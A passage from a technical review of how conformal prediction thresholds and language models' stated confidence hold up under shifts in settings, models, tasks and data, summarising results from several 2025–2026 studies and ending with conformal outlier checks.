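| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| DBPedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% | 1.05 | 1.02 |

Coverage fell most on MMLU-Pro, where the correct answer is often far from the top of the model's ranking. It hardly changed on MobileActions. The DBPedia-14 average combines results ranging from 79.5% for Qwen2.5-3B to 94.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, two sizes of the same model. A developer therefore can't infer the effect on one size from a test of another.

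Most of the coverage loss occurred at the lowest temperature. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the 4-bit precision but averaged over all four temperatures, mismatched thresholds gave 84.2% coverage on MMLU-Pro. Coverage was 63.9% at temperature 0.5, so it must have averaged about 91% at the other three. Some combinations still failed badly. On DBPedia-14, the worst coverage in this test was 89% for one model and 22% for another.

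Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and precision can each cause losses on their own. The evidence for temperature is strong, but the averages are weaker evidence about precision because nine of the 11 mismatched thresholds for any setting come from a different temperature.

### The cost of protection against unknown settings

A developer who knows the new settings can recalibrate by running the model on the same calibration questions under those settings and computing a new threshold. The existing labels are still valid, so this takes computing time but no new labels. But whoever compresses the model, or lets users adjust its temperature, may not know that a displayed percentage depends on these settings.

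Doula and Mühlhäuser tested two conservative methods for systems that can't detect which settings are in use. MaxThr calibrates a threshold for each of the 12 settings and always uses the largest, which guarantees at least 90% coverage under all 12. Latent-robust uses the model's probabilities to count how many answers each of the 12 thresholds would let in. From these counts, it lists the plausible settings and uses the largest of their thresholds. Half of its 10% error allowance covers the chance that the list omits the true settings, which leaves 5% for missed answers and makes its thresholds higher.

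Both methods restored coverage for nearly all combinations of model and benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, MaxThr had 92% coverage with 7.5 options per set, compared with 7.1 for a threshold calibrated at the right settings. Latent-robust had 97% coverage with 8.6 options. Latent-robust did worst with Qwen2.5-3B on CommonsenseQA, where its sets held an average of 4.96 of the five options, compared with 1.49 for a threshold calibrated at the right settings.

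MaxThr seems to enlarge the prediction sets only slightly in this test because a temperature of 0.5 requires one of the highest thresholds anyway. It would enlarge them more at other temperatures. In the example with three answers, a threshold of 0.90 restores the second answer at temperature 0.5, but at temperature 2 it includes all three. Even at 0.5, MaxThr enlarged Gemma-2-2B's sets on DBPedia-14 from 3.5 to 6.0 categories, and Latent-robust enlarged them to 10.8.

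Mixing calibration data from all 12 settings does not help much. The resulting threshold guarantees 90% coverage on average over the same mix of settings, but it covered only 68.6% of MMLU-Pro questions when the model was fixed at 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5.

### Calibrating on another model's claims

Replacing the model that writes the answers is a larger change than adjusting its temperature. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how this replacement affects conformal factuality in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up relevant text and the model bases its answer on it. Chen and colleagues gave the model suitable reference text directly so that search errors would not affect the results. The tasks were biographies with the person's Wikipedia page, Natural Questions with a relevant passage, and competition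 maths problems with notes on the required background.

Chen and colleagues tested answers from three small open-weight models, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2 families. They set one threshold on 50 questions answered by the same model and another on the GPT-4 claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had checked by hand. With the threshold set on the GPT-4 claims, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large for the maths problems. Chen and colleagues plot these losses but don't list the numbers.

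Some methods of scoring claims, which used a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another, seemed to withstand the change with Qwen3-4B. They stayed near the target but removed many more true claims. The same methods did not withstand the change with Llama-3.2-3B.

The swap also changed who labelled the claims. People labelled the GPT-4 claims, whereas GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled the others. When two graduate students labelled 200 claims from the biographies, they agreed with each other on 73% and with GPT-5-nano on about 77%. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from different standards for what counts as false. The calibration sets were also small. With 50 questions and a 90% target, coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points even without a shift, so only the larger drops are convincing.

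### Planting false claims in the answers

In a second test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each answer with plausible false ones. GPT-5-nano wrote the replacements, and the researchers kept only those the model judged it might have produced itself. The threshold still came from answers without planted claims. As the proportion of false claims rose, the share of clean answers dropped sharply on all three tasks. On the maths problems it fell quickly even at 10%, since a slightly altered number can look as plausible as the right one.

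The drop is so steep because an answer counts as clean only if no false claim survives the filter. Suppose that 90% of filtered answers are clean, and that the filter catches a planted false claim 80% of the time. Planting one such claim in each answer lowers the share of clean answers to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If five of the ten claims in an answer are false and the filter catches each one independently, the share falls to 0.9 × 0.8⁵, or 29%.

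These conditions are deliberately severe. If half the claims in a model's answers suddenly became false, its threshold would be a lesser problem. But misleading source documents, or an attacker who can edit the documents, could plausibly produce milder versions of these conditions.

Chen and colleagues then planted false claims in the calibration answers as well. With 25% in the test answers, calibrating with only 10% left the filter well short of its target. Calibrating with 25% restored the guarantee, and 50% made the filter stricter than necessary. Matching the rates works because it makes the calibration and test data exchangeable again, but the developer has to know roughly how many false claims to expect. It also left many more answers with no claims at all, because the filter couldn't distinguish the planted claims from the true ones and met the target by deleting both. This loss was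 worst for the maths problems.

### Measuring how much of an answer survives

An empty answer counts as free of false claims, so the usual factuality rate can't reveal this kind of loss. Chen and colleagues propose four additional measures:

- The non-empty rate is the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- Non-vacuous factuality is the share of these non-empty answers that contain no false claim.
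- Sufficient correctness is the share of outputs with enough correct information to answer the question.
- Conditional sufficient correctness counts only the questions for which the unfiltered answer was already sufficient, which separates damage done by the filter from failures of the model.

The first two determine the rate that a conformal guarantee controls:

share without false claims = 1 − non-empty rate × (1 − non-vacuous factuality)

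A system can therefore meet its target either by making its answers more accurate or by giving fewer of them. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) shows how much giving fewer answers can contribute even when the data have not shifted. Rehman and Yeh let GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, search for evidence up to three times per question, then filtered the claims in its answers. They took 60 questions from each of three datasets and randomly split each set into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, repeating the split 100 times. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts.

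| Questions | Fully supported answers, no filter | Non-empty answers, 90% target | Non-empty answers, 95% target | Fully supported non-empty answers, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 85.3% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 95.6% |
| HotpotQA | 81.4% | 79.6% | 36.5% | 95.2% |
| Natural Questions | 65.3% | 51.4% | 17.2% | 89.1% |

On Natural Questions, about 98% of outputs contained no unsupported claim, above the 95% target. But 83% of them were empty, and only 89% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. Even without a data shift, the statement "95% of our answers contain no unsupported claims" would have been false for the answers users could read.

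The small calibration sets explain part of this. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the formula picks the highest of the 30 scores, so one convincing false claim can set the threshold for all claims. The scoring method matters too. Rehman and Yeh scored claims by their similarity to the retrieved text, using the same small model for every system, so GPT-6 Luna's ability to judge its own claims did not affect the scores. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, kept slightly more non-empty answers on all three datasets at the 95% target. But this is weak evidence of which model is more accurate, because each model also labelled its own claims as supported or not.

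### Medical summaries that stayed within the limit

Old thresholds sometimes still work when the data shift. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks medical summaries written by a language model. It flags summary sentences that the source may not support and points to important source sentences that the summary may have left out. It limits the average share of omissions it misses per document, here to 15%.

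The omission thresholds were calibrated on one of five collections of documents, then tested on that collection and on others. The table gives the share of omissions missed, with bold for tests on the collection used for calibration.

| Calibrated on | Tested on conversations | Tested on hospital stays | Tested on chest X-rays | Tested on discharge records | Tested on research articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
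| Doctor–patient conversations | **5.2%** | 5.2% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| Hospital stays | 7.9% | **10.3%** | 0.4% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 10.4% | 5.9% | **2.1%** | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| Discharge records | 9.5% | 15.5% | 0.6% | **9.1%** | 7.9% |
| Research articles | 8.3% | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.1% | **7.4%** |

Nineteen of the 20 transfers stayed within 15%, and the other exceeded it by half a point. Bedi and colleagues attribute this to the thresholds' initial margin and state that the guarantee does not apply after a transfer. The margin comes partly from Learn-Then-Test, which they ran at 95% confidence. Four of the five collections had 350 calibration documents available, and with that many, a threshold passes only if its measured risk is about 11% or lower.

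The margin below the 15% limit protects against an unlucky draw of calibration documents. Its size doesn't depend on how different the next collection will be, so it was luck that it was large enough in all but one of the 20 transfers. In eight transfers, the risk was higher than it would have been with a threshold calibrated on the collection being tested, by up to 5.2 percentage points. If every collection had started exactly at the 15% limit and changed by the same amounts, all eight would have exceeded it instead of one.

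In the other 12 transfers the risk fell, which means the transferred thresholds flagged more of the missing content, probably because they flagged more sentences overall. Bedi and colleagues describe transferred thresholds as inefficient but don't report how much more a reviewer would have to read. Even with the right thresholds, a reviewer had to look at 26% of the source sentences for chest X-rays and 72% for research articles.

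The margin was smaller for the limit on unsupported sentences, which applies to the probability that a summary contains at least one unsupported sentence without a flag. For discharge records, this probability was about 13% with random splits. It rose to 17.5% when Bedi and colleagues calibrated on the shorter documents and tested on the longer ones. The other four collections stayed below 15%, and all five stayed below 15% when the longer documents were used for calibration. Length matters because each additional sentence is another chance of an error. If every sentence has a 0.4% chance of being unsupported and unflagged, a summary of 30 sentences has an 11% chance of containing at least one such sentence, and a summary of 45 has a 17% chance.

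The miss rate can also exceed the limit when the labeller changes. GPT-5 had labelled the calibration documents. When two clinicians labelled 15 of the doctor–patient conversations, the system missed 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. Fifteen conversations are too few for a precise estimate, but both rates come from the same summaries and thresholds.

Bedi and colleagues also added artificial errors to the calibration labels to simulate a poor labeller. Errors that coincided with the mistakes of GPT-5-mini, the model that scores sentences when the system is in use, did the most harm. They raised the risk of an unflagged unsupported sentence to 27% for discharge records.

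### Other thresholds moved to new data

Smaller tests showed both kinds of failure, lost coverage and lost usefulness. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) presents a method that approves the opening steps of a model's reasoning while keeping the risk that they contain an error to at most 5%. When the threshold came from arithmetic exercises, the risk on the word problems of GSM8K was 14.8%. When the threshold came from GSM8K, the risk on the arithmetic exercises was 5.1%, which the paper rightly does not count as a success of the guarantee.

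*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) applied 90% intervals for language models' ratings, calibrated on one collection of comparisons, to two others. Coverage was 71.2% and 82.4%. Setting new thresholds with human ratings from the new collections raised it to 94.0% and 94.6%. The formula that turns judgments into ratings had worked almost as well on the new collections as on the original, so good point estimates on new data did not show that the intervals were still valid.

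In other tests, the error rate stayed low because the models answered few questions or none. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used MMLU to calibrate thresholds for when a model may answer, then applied them to the science questions in ARC. One model answered 28.8% of the questions, compared with 69.5% when the thresholds were calibrated on ARC. The Qwen and Gemma models answered none.

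*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) reports eight transfers between datasets for a system that sorts security alerts and passes doubtful ones to a person. All eight kept the error rate below the 5% limit, but in one the system handled only 4.3% of alerts by itself. That transfer applied a threshold from a task with two categories to a harder task with three. The reverse transfer did not reduce the share of alerts the system handled by itself. The threshold from the easier task was far too strict here, whereas the one moved from arithmetic to GSM8K was too lenient, so the difficulty of the two tasks is evidently not enough to predict which way a threshold will fail.

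### Comparing the three main audits

The studies of model settings, retrieved text and medical summaries measured different kinds of error, so their results can't be ranked against each other. They do show that the effect of a shift depends heavily on what changed and on how close the system already was to its limit.

| What changed | Target | Error or coverage with the old threshold | Effect on usefulness |
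|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and precision (MMLU-Pro) | 90% coverage | 63.9% coverage on average, 50.8% at worst | Sets shrank from 7.1 to 4.0 options. Protection against all 12 settings enlarged them to 7.5 or 8.6. |
| Model that wrote the calibration claims | Several levels of factuality | Below target in many cases, most clearly for maths | The scoring methods that held up removed many more true claims. |
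| False claims planted in the answers | Several levels of factuality | Far below target, and worse with more false claims | Matched calibration restored the target but left many more answers empty. |
| Collection of medical documents | At most 15% of omissions missed | 0.4% to 15.5% missed | Reviewers probably had to read more than necessary, by an unknown amount. |

Lowering the temperature did the most clearly measured damage, although developers would consider it the smallest change in the table, far smaller than replacing hospital records with research articles. The medical thresholds had a margin of several points, but the multiple-choice thresholds had almost none, because split conformal prediction with thousands of calibration questions achieves almost exactly its target rate. A large calibration set makes the advertised rate more precise under the original conditions but leaves less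 margin when they change.

### Which models and tasks the evidence covers

None of the three main audits applied an existing threshold to a leading model from 2026. Doula and Mühlhäuser's models date from 2023 to early 2025, and Chen and colleagues used models with at most 4 billion parameters for their stress tests. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the summaries in the medical transfers. The test with 272 pairs of subjects used similarly old models, and *Beyond Surface Statistics* used Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Vicuna-13B for its tests across subjects. Many of these methods need the model's probabilities or internal values, which are easiest to get from models that researchers can run themselves. Rehman and Yeh tested a more current model, GPT-6 Luna, but only on questions from the same pool as the calibration questions.

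The results for MobileActions suggest that a model strong enough to rank the correct answer first nearly every time would lose less coverage when its temperature falls. But people also give stronger models harder questions, and on those the correct answer may again rank second or third. Newer models can also need more checking. When Bedi and colleagues recalibrated their system for summaries by GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had to flag 37% to 62% of the sentences to meet the same limit, compared with about 14% for Llama-3.3-70B. They suggest that the newer models wrote more sentences that the scorer rated as only partly supported.

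Much of the evidence also comes from multiple-choice questions, which avoid the disputed labels and empty answers that come with free text. Apart from CoFact's test on real ChatGPT prompts, most of these shifts are sudden swaps between benchmarks. Such swaps show that an old threshold can fail badly, but they don't show how often thresholds fail when a chatbot's users, questions and settings change gradually.

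## Does a model's own stated confidence hold up better on unfamiliar material?

A conformal threshold is set from calibration data and stays fixed even when the next question is unlike that data. A language model can output a confidence level with each answer, such as "95%" for one and "40%" for the next, without a calibration set. Researchers call this verbalized confidence. It comes without any guarantee, so the case for relying on it has to rest on experiments. They would have to show that stated confidence falls on less familiar material by about as much as accuracy does.

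### How models learn to state their confidence

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 publications since 2022 and found that most relied on prompting and expressed confidence only as numbers. Prompts differ in how much they make a model compare alternatives. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested one in which the model reasons, answers and then gives a single number. In another, the model gives several candidate answers, plus "none of the above", with confidences that add up to 100%. A system can also query the model five times with the same question and average the results.

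Without special training, models mostly state high confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The problem may lie in how models report their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal information about whether they will be right is fairly accurate but almost unrelated to the internal signal behind the number they state.

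Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an early approach that fine-tuned GPT-3 to write percentages such as "61%". Another approach used a separate predictor to choose phrases expressing confidence for a chatbot's answers. Fine-tuning of this kind needs a correct confidence for every training example. Nobody knows those values, so researchers had to use substitutes, such as the model's average accuracy on similar questions.

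A proper scoring rule avoids the problem, because it needs only to know whether each answer was right. The usual choice is the Brier score, which penalises a stated confidence *c* by (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right and by *c*² if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability η, the average penalty is

η(1 − η) + (*c* − η)²

The average penalty is smallest when *c* equals η. A model that is right 70% of the time has an average penalty of 0.21 if its stated confidence is 70% and 0.30 if it is 100%.

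Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, applied this rule to the confidence a model states in writing. Their method takes the probability *qᵢ* that the model gives to each number *i* from 0 to 100, and uses the average Σ *qᵢ*(*y* − *i*/100)² as the penalty, where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They proved that the penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. Training used 2,000 questions and took four minutes.

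Reinforcement learning, which has a model try many answers and rewards the better ones, can use the same penalty. A common reward is *y* − (*c* − *y*)². The first *y* rewards correct answers, because a model trained on the penalty alone could do well by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. For longer texts, Band and colleagues proposed in 2024 that someone read a passage and forecast the answers to related questions, with the model rewarded when those forecasts are well calibrated.

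In all these methods, the reward depends on the training questions. It puts no direct pressure on what the model says about anything else.

### Wrong order and wrong level

On new material, a model's stated confidence can be wrong in its overall level or in how it ranks answers, and the two failures call for different remedies. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 100 answers and 60% to another 100, and on familiar questions 90 and 60 of them are right. On new material, it again gives each number to 100 answers, but only 60 and 30 are right. The ranking still holds, because the answers given 90% are right more often, but the level is 30 points too high. A developer who learns this can subtract 30 from both numbers.

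On some other material, 45 answers are right in each group. The overall accuracy is the same as before, but the model's stated confidence no longer ranks answers by how likely they are to be right. The developer can replace both numbers with "45%", which is correct on average but doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

A correction to the level needs few labels because it has only one or two unknowns, such as the constants in the Platt scaling that Shen used. Fifty labelled answers are enough to estimate average accuracy with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That would turn a 30-point error into a much smaller one, although certifying a phrase would still take several hundred labels. As Shen's theorem on ordering implies, no number of extra labels restores a lost ranking. (If the ranking were consistently reversed, labels would reveal that and the developer could flip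 it.)

A better ranking requires more information about each answer, and repeated sampling can supply some. When Wang and Zhang averaged the confidence from the reason-first prompt over five samples, the chance that a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one rose from 72% to 81%. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, instead look up the labelled questions most similar to the new one and check how often the model got those right. A small classifier combines this rate with the model's own confidence scores. They report consistent improvements across datasets and models, but their labelled questions came from the same task as the new ones. On unfamiliar material, even the most similar labelled question may be very different from the new one.

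### Harder questions, same confidence

In Wang and Zhang's results, stated confidence fails to match accuracy but still tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. They gave four models 500 questions from each dataset, and GPT-5.1 judged the answers. In the table, "ranking" is again the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and "gap" is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. All results are for the prompt that asks for reasoning and then one number.

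| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ranking | TriviaQA gap | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ranking | HotpotQA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.5% | 73.7% | 48.0 | 26.5% | 73.2% | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.0% | 69.2% | 24.8 | 35.1% | 70.5% | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 6.7 | 56.1% | 77.6% | 31.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.8% | 78.7% | 5.1 | 62.4% | 83.1% | 11.8 |

Qwen3-30B's accuracy halved between the two datasets, but the gaps suggest that its average stated confidence fell only from about 97% to about 93%. A user would have seen almost the same confidence when the model was usually right as when it was usually wrong. Yet the ranking was no worse on HotpotQA for three of the models, and half a point worse for the fourth.

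The prompt that spreads confidence over several candidates did much better, reducing Qwen3-30B's gap on HotpotQA to 13 points when averaged over five samples. But sampling can also overcorrect. On CoQA, which asks about short passages, GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time, and sampling widened its gap under the reason-first prompt from 1 point to 11, probably because a few inconsistent samples lowered its confidence. None of these models had learned its confidence from one dataset before being tested on the other, so the comparison is between easier and harder questions, though the effect would be the same for a developer who had checked the numbers only on TriviaQA.

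### Phrases that change their meaning

Phrases do worse than numbers as a measure of confidence when the subject changes. The accuracy of answers containing a given phrase changes, and so does the ranking of phrases by accuracy. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) let seven models choose their own expressions, such as "fairly certain", on seven datasets that included law, medicine and school maths. For each phrase, they measured how often answers containing it were right on one part of a dataset, then used that rate as the phrase's confidence on the rest of the dataset and on the other six.

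The average gap for phrases was 8.2 points within a dataset. Across datasets it was 17.7, slightly worse than the 16.6 for numbers that the models stated directly. The gap grew less for stronger models, from 8.6 to 11.8 points for GPT-4o compared with 7.9 to 23.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison within a dataset favours phrases because only the phrases used labelled answers.

A phrase's accuracy changed between datasets, mostly following the model's overall accuracy on each one. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed. On a scale where 1 means the same order on every dataset and 0 means no relation, the models averaged 0.21 and the best reached 0.37. The result barely changed when Liu and colleagues kept only phrases that appeared at least 100 times. Chance may still explain part of the instability, because the phrases differed little in accuracy. Over 100 uses, a phrase that is right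 80% of the time has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is enough for it to swap places with a phrase of similar accuracy.

If a developer certifies the phrase "fairly certain" on one subject and lets the model decide when to use it, the certificate is therefore unlikely to apply to another subject. Ulmer and colleagues found similar inconsistency in five commercial models. Confident wording tracked correct answers almost perfectly in some settings but went with wrong answers in others.

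### What training on one subject teaches about another

Li and colleagues trained three small models on HotpotQA alone and tested them on HotpotQA and four new datasets: GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several unstated steps. Training cut Llama-3.1-8B's gap from 48 points to 4 on HotpotQA, and from 23 to 13 on average across the new datasets. The remaining gap on the new datasets was about three times as large as on HotpotQA. The ranking on the new datasets improved from 57% to 66%. But on TruthfulQA, Llama's gap was still 20 points and its ranking 57%, and on StrategyQA, Ministral-8B's ranking was 51%, no better than guessing.

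The training used only numbers, but some of its effect carried over to ordinary hedges. When Li and colleagues asked the trained Llama model to express uncertainty in its own words, it wrote sentences like "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken." GPT-4o then estimated the confidence these sentences implied, though a person might read them differently. The average gap over all five datasets was 15 points, compared with 11 for numbers.

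In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models on maths problems and had them state their confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and its reward depends on the share of several attempts that succeed. After reasoning, it estimates whether that particular answer is right. The table shows the results for the second estimate. GPQA is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

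| Test | Accuracy, 7B model | Ranking, 7B model | Gap, 7B model | Accuracy, 30B model | Ranking, 30B model | Gap, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (as in training) | 78.0% | 80.6% | 2.8 | 81.7% | 79.7% | 2.2 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 58.5% | 9.3 | 58.0% | 73.1% | 2.5 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 80.9% | 8.2 | 57.0% | 85.7% | 11.1 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 66.9% | 29.6 | 4.9% | 67.3% | 39.9 |

On unfamiliar material, a model's stated confidence can be wrong in its overall level, and it can fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, the 7B model's level was off by only 9 points, but its confidence was hardly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and new labels would not change that. On TriviaQA, the 30B model ranked its answers better than it did in maths, and a small correction to the level would make its numbers accurate. On SimpleQA, the same model was right 5% of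 the time, but its average confidence was as high as 45%.

The best result in the table is the 30B model on GPQA, where the confidence it learned from maths was as accurate as it was on maths. Finlay and colleagues attribute this to the match between each number and its reward. When they swapped the two rewards, the gap on GPQA rose from 2.5 to 14.3 points, and it rose on the other two new datasets too. They chose the version of each model that did best on the maths test, so the maths results look slightly better than they should. The other three datasets played no part in the choice, so their results don't have this bias.

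### Why reinforcement learning leaves the numbers too high

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, investigated why models remain overconfident after reinforcement learning. Before this training, three recent open-weight models gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers to maths problems. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, and Wang and colleagues proved that its push towards or away from a given confidence number is proportional to how often the model already uses that number. A model that almost never states 20% confidence therefore has little chance to learn when it should. After training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

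To fix this, they fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 answers that were right and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% were right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. The fine-tuning data contain equally many examples of each target, so the model learns to use the whole scale.

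They trained Qwen3-8B on maths, then tested it on eight maths benchmarks and on eight from other areas, mostly general knowledge and reading.

| Training | Ranking, maths | Ranking, other areas | Gap, maths | Gap, other areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 65.7% | 34.4 | 46.9 |
| Reward for right answers only | 73.2% | 64.2% | 31.5 | 51.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | 79.9% | 61.2% | 14.2 | 25.5 |
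| Reward that includes the Brier score | 82.4% | 69.4% | 14.5 | 31.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then that reward | 86.3% | 71.3% | 8.6 | 18.2 |

Fine-tuning alone nearly halved the gap in other areas but made the ranking worse than in the untrained model. A developer who looked only at the gap would have counted this as a success. Adding reinforcement learning improved both measures, but the gap was still twice as large in other areas as in maths, and the ranking was 15 points lower. Rewarding only right answers, as developers often do when training reasoning models, made confidence in other areas worse on both measures.

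### Leading models in 2026

The trained models in these experiments are small, and there is less evidence about the strongest models. Some of it comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale Labs asks each model for its confidence and calculates a calibration error, in which large gaps between confidence and accuracy count more than small ones. In the February 2026 results listed in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 46% and a calibration error of 50%, Claude Opus 4.6 had 34% and 46%, and GPT-5 Pro had 32% and 49%.

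The three errors are similar, but they reflect different levels of stated confidence because the models differ in accuracy. A model that said "100%" every time would have an error of 54% at Gemini's accuracy and 68% at GPT-5 Pro's. Gemini was therefore close to claiming certainty on every question, while GPT-5 Pro expressed considerably more doubt. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from mistakes in the benchmark, since one investigation suggested that around 30% of its text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. Newer models have since replaced all three.

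System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe the problem more often in words than in numbers. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Neither finding shows how accurate a stated "90%" would be on an unfamiliar subject.

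### Using stated confidence as a nonconformity score

A developer can combine a model's stated confidence with a conformal threshold. *Beyond Surface Statistics* notes that the conformal procedure accepts any fixed score for the reliability of an answer. The model states a confidence *c* for each candidate answer, and 1 − *c* becomes the nonconformity score. A developer can do this even when a commercial interface hides the model's probabilities.

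When calibration questions and new questions are exchangeable, uniform overconfidence doesn't change the conformal prediction sets. If the model adds 20 points to every confidence, the threshold moves by the same 20 points and the sets stay the same. But the sets do get larger if the model's confidences rank the answers poorly.

The method of scoring also has to stay fixed, including the wording of the prompt. Wang and Zhang tested a method that combines answers to prompts asking for more or less caution. GPT-5-mini was right on 96% of CoQA questions, but the method's confidence was off by 44 points, probably because the model responded too strongly to the most cautious prompt. If an operator edits the prompt after calibration, the old threshold can fail just as it does after a change of temperature.

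When the questions shift, stated confidence adds no guarantee, but it can make the prediction sets respond better to unfamiliar questions. How much it helps depends on the form of the score. Suppose the score is 1 − *c*, where *c* is an answer's stated confidence, and the threshold is 0.80. The set then includes every answer with a stated confidence of at least 20%. If a model has no information about which of ten options is correct on an unfamiliar question and assigns 10% to each, the set is empty, even though those confidences accurately reflect its uncertainty.

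A cumulative score avoids this. The system adds answers to the set in order of confidence, highest first, until their confidences add up to a required total, such as 90%. On an easy question with 95% confidence in A, the set is {A}. On the ten-option question, the set contains nine options, and the right answer is among them nine times out of ten. If the stated confidences were accurate for every question, these sets would keep their coverage however the mix of questions changed. Conformal calibration corrects for the inaccuracy found in the old data, for example by raising the required total from 90% to 97% for an overconfident model.

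That correction is learned from the old questions, and the experiments above show how much the inaccuracy can change on new ones. For the 30B model in *CALIBER*, a correction learned on maths would have been about right for GPQA and far too small for SimpleQA. Shen's thresholds, which used stated confidence, failed for the same reason when he moved them from science questions to TruthfulQA.

It is hard to say in general whether stated confidence or a conformal threshold copes better with unfamiliar material, because studies of stated confidence measured gaps and rankings, while audits of old thresholds measured coverage and error limits, mostly on other models. After suitable training, stated confidence tended to move in the right direction, whereas the prediction sets for philosophy questions in Dubey and Huo's test got smaller as they missed the correct answer more often. But only the conformal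 procedure can use a fresh sample of labelled questions to produce a new coverage guarantee, although the new sets will have to include most of the candidates if the scores no longer rank correct answers above wrong ones.

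## Can a system tell that its guarantee has lapsed, and what may it then say?

A fresh sample of labelled questions restores the coverage guarantee, but the developer first has to notice that the old guarantee has lapsed. Some checks test whether a single question is unlike the calibration questions, and others test whether the whole stream of questions has changed.

### Checking a single question

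The check for a single question reuses the rank argument. The developer chooses a measure of how unusual a question is, such as its distance from the most similar questions in a stored collection. They apply this measure to *m* reference questions from the same source as the calibration questions. A new question then gets a conformal p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of reference questions at least as distant) / (*m* + 1)

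Suppose there are 99 reference questions, and two of them are at least as distant as the new one. The p-value is then 3/100, or 0.03. If the new question came from the same source as the reference questions, its distance would be equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so a p-value of 0.03 or less would occur 3% of the time. A system that declines to answer whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less therefore declines at most 5% of questions from that source.

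The p-value is not the probability that the question is familiar. Suppose 2% of 10,000 questions come from a new subject, and the check flags 60% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 120 unfamiliar questions and 490 familiar ones, so about four out of five flagged questions are familiar. For the question in the example, the system can truthfully say only, "This question is more unusual than 97 of our 99 reference questions."

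The 60% in this example is an assumption, because the rank argument limits only false alarms. A check that ignored the question and drew a random number would also flag 5% of familiar questions, but only 5% of unfamiliar ones. Angelopoulos and Bates note that how well a check catches outliers depends heavily on the score. A distance score can't detect that a question's correct answer changed last week, because the wording is still familiar.

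The 5% is also an average over the reference sets the developer might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that the p-values of different questions depend on one another because they share a reference set. With 99 reference questions, the share of familiar questions flagged has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across reference sets.

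### Declining unfamiliar instructions

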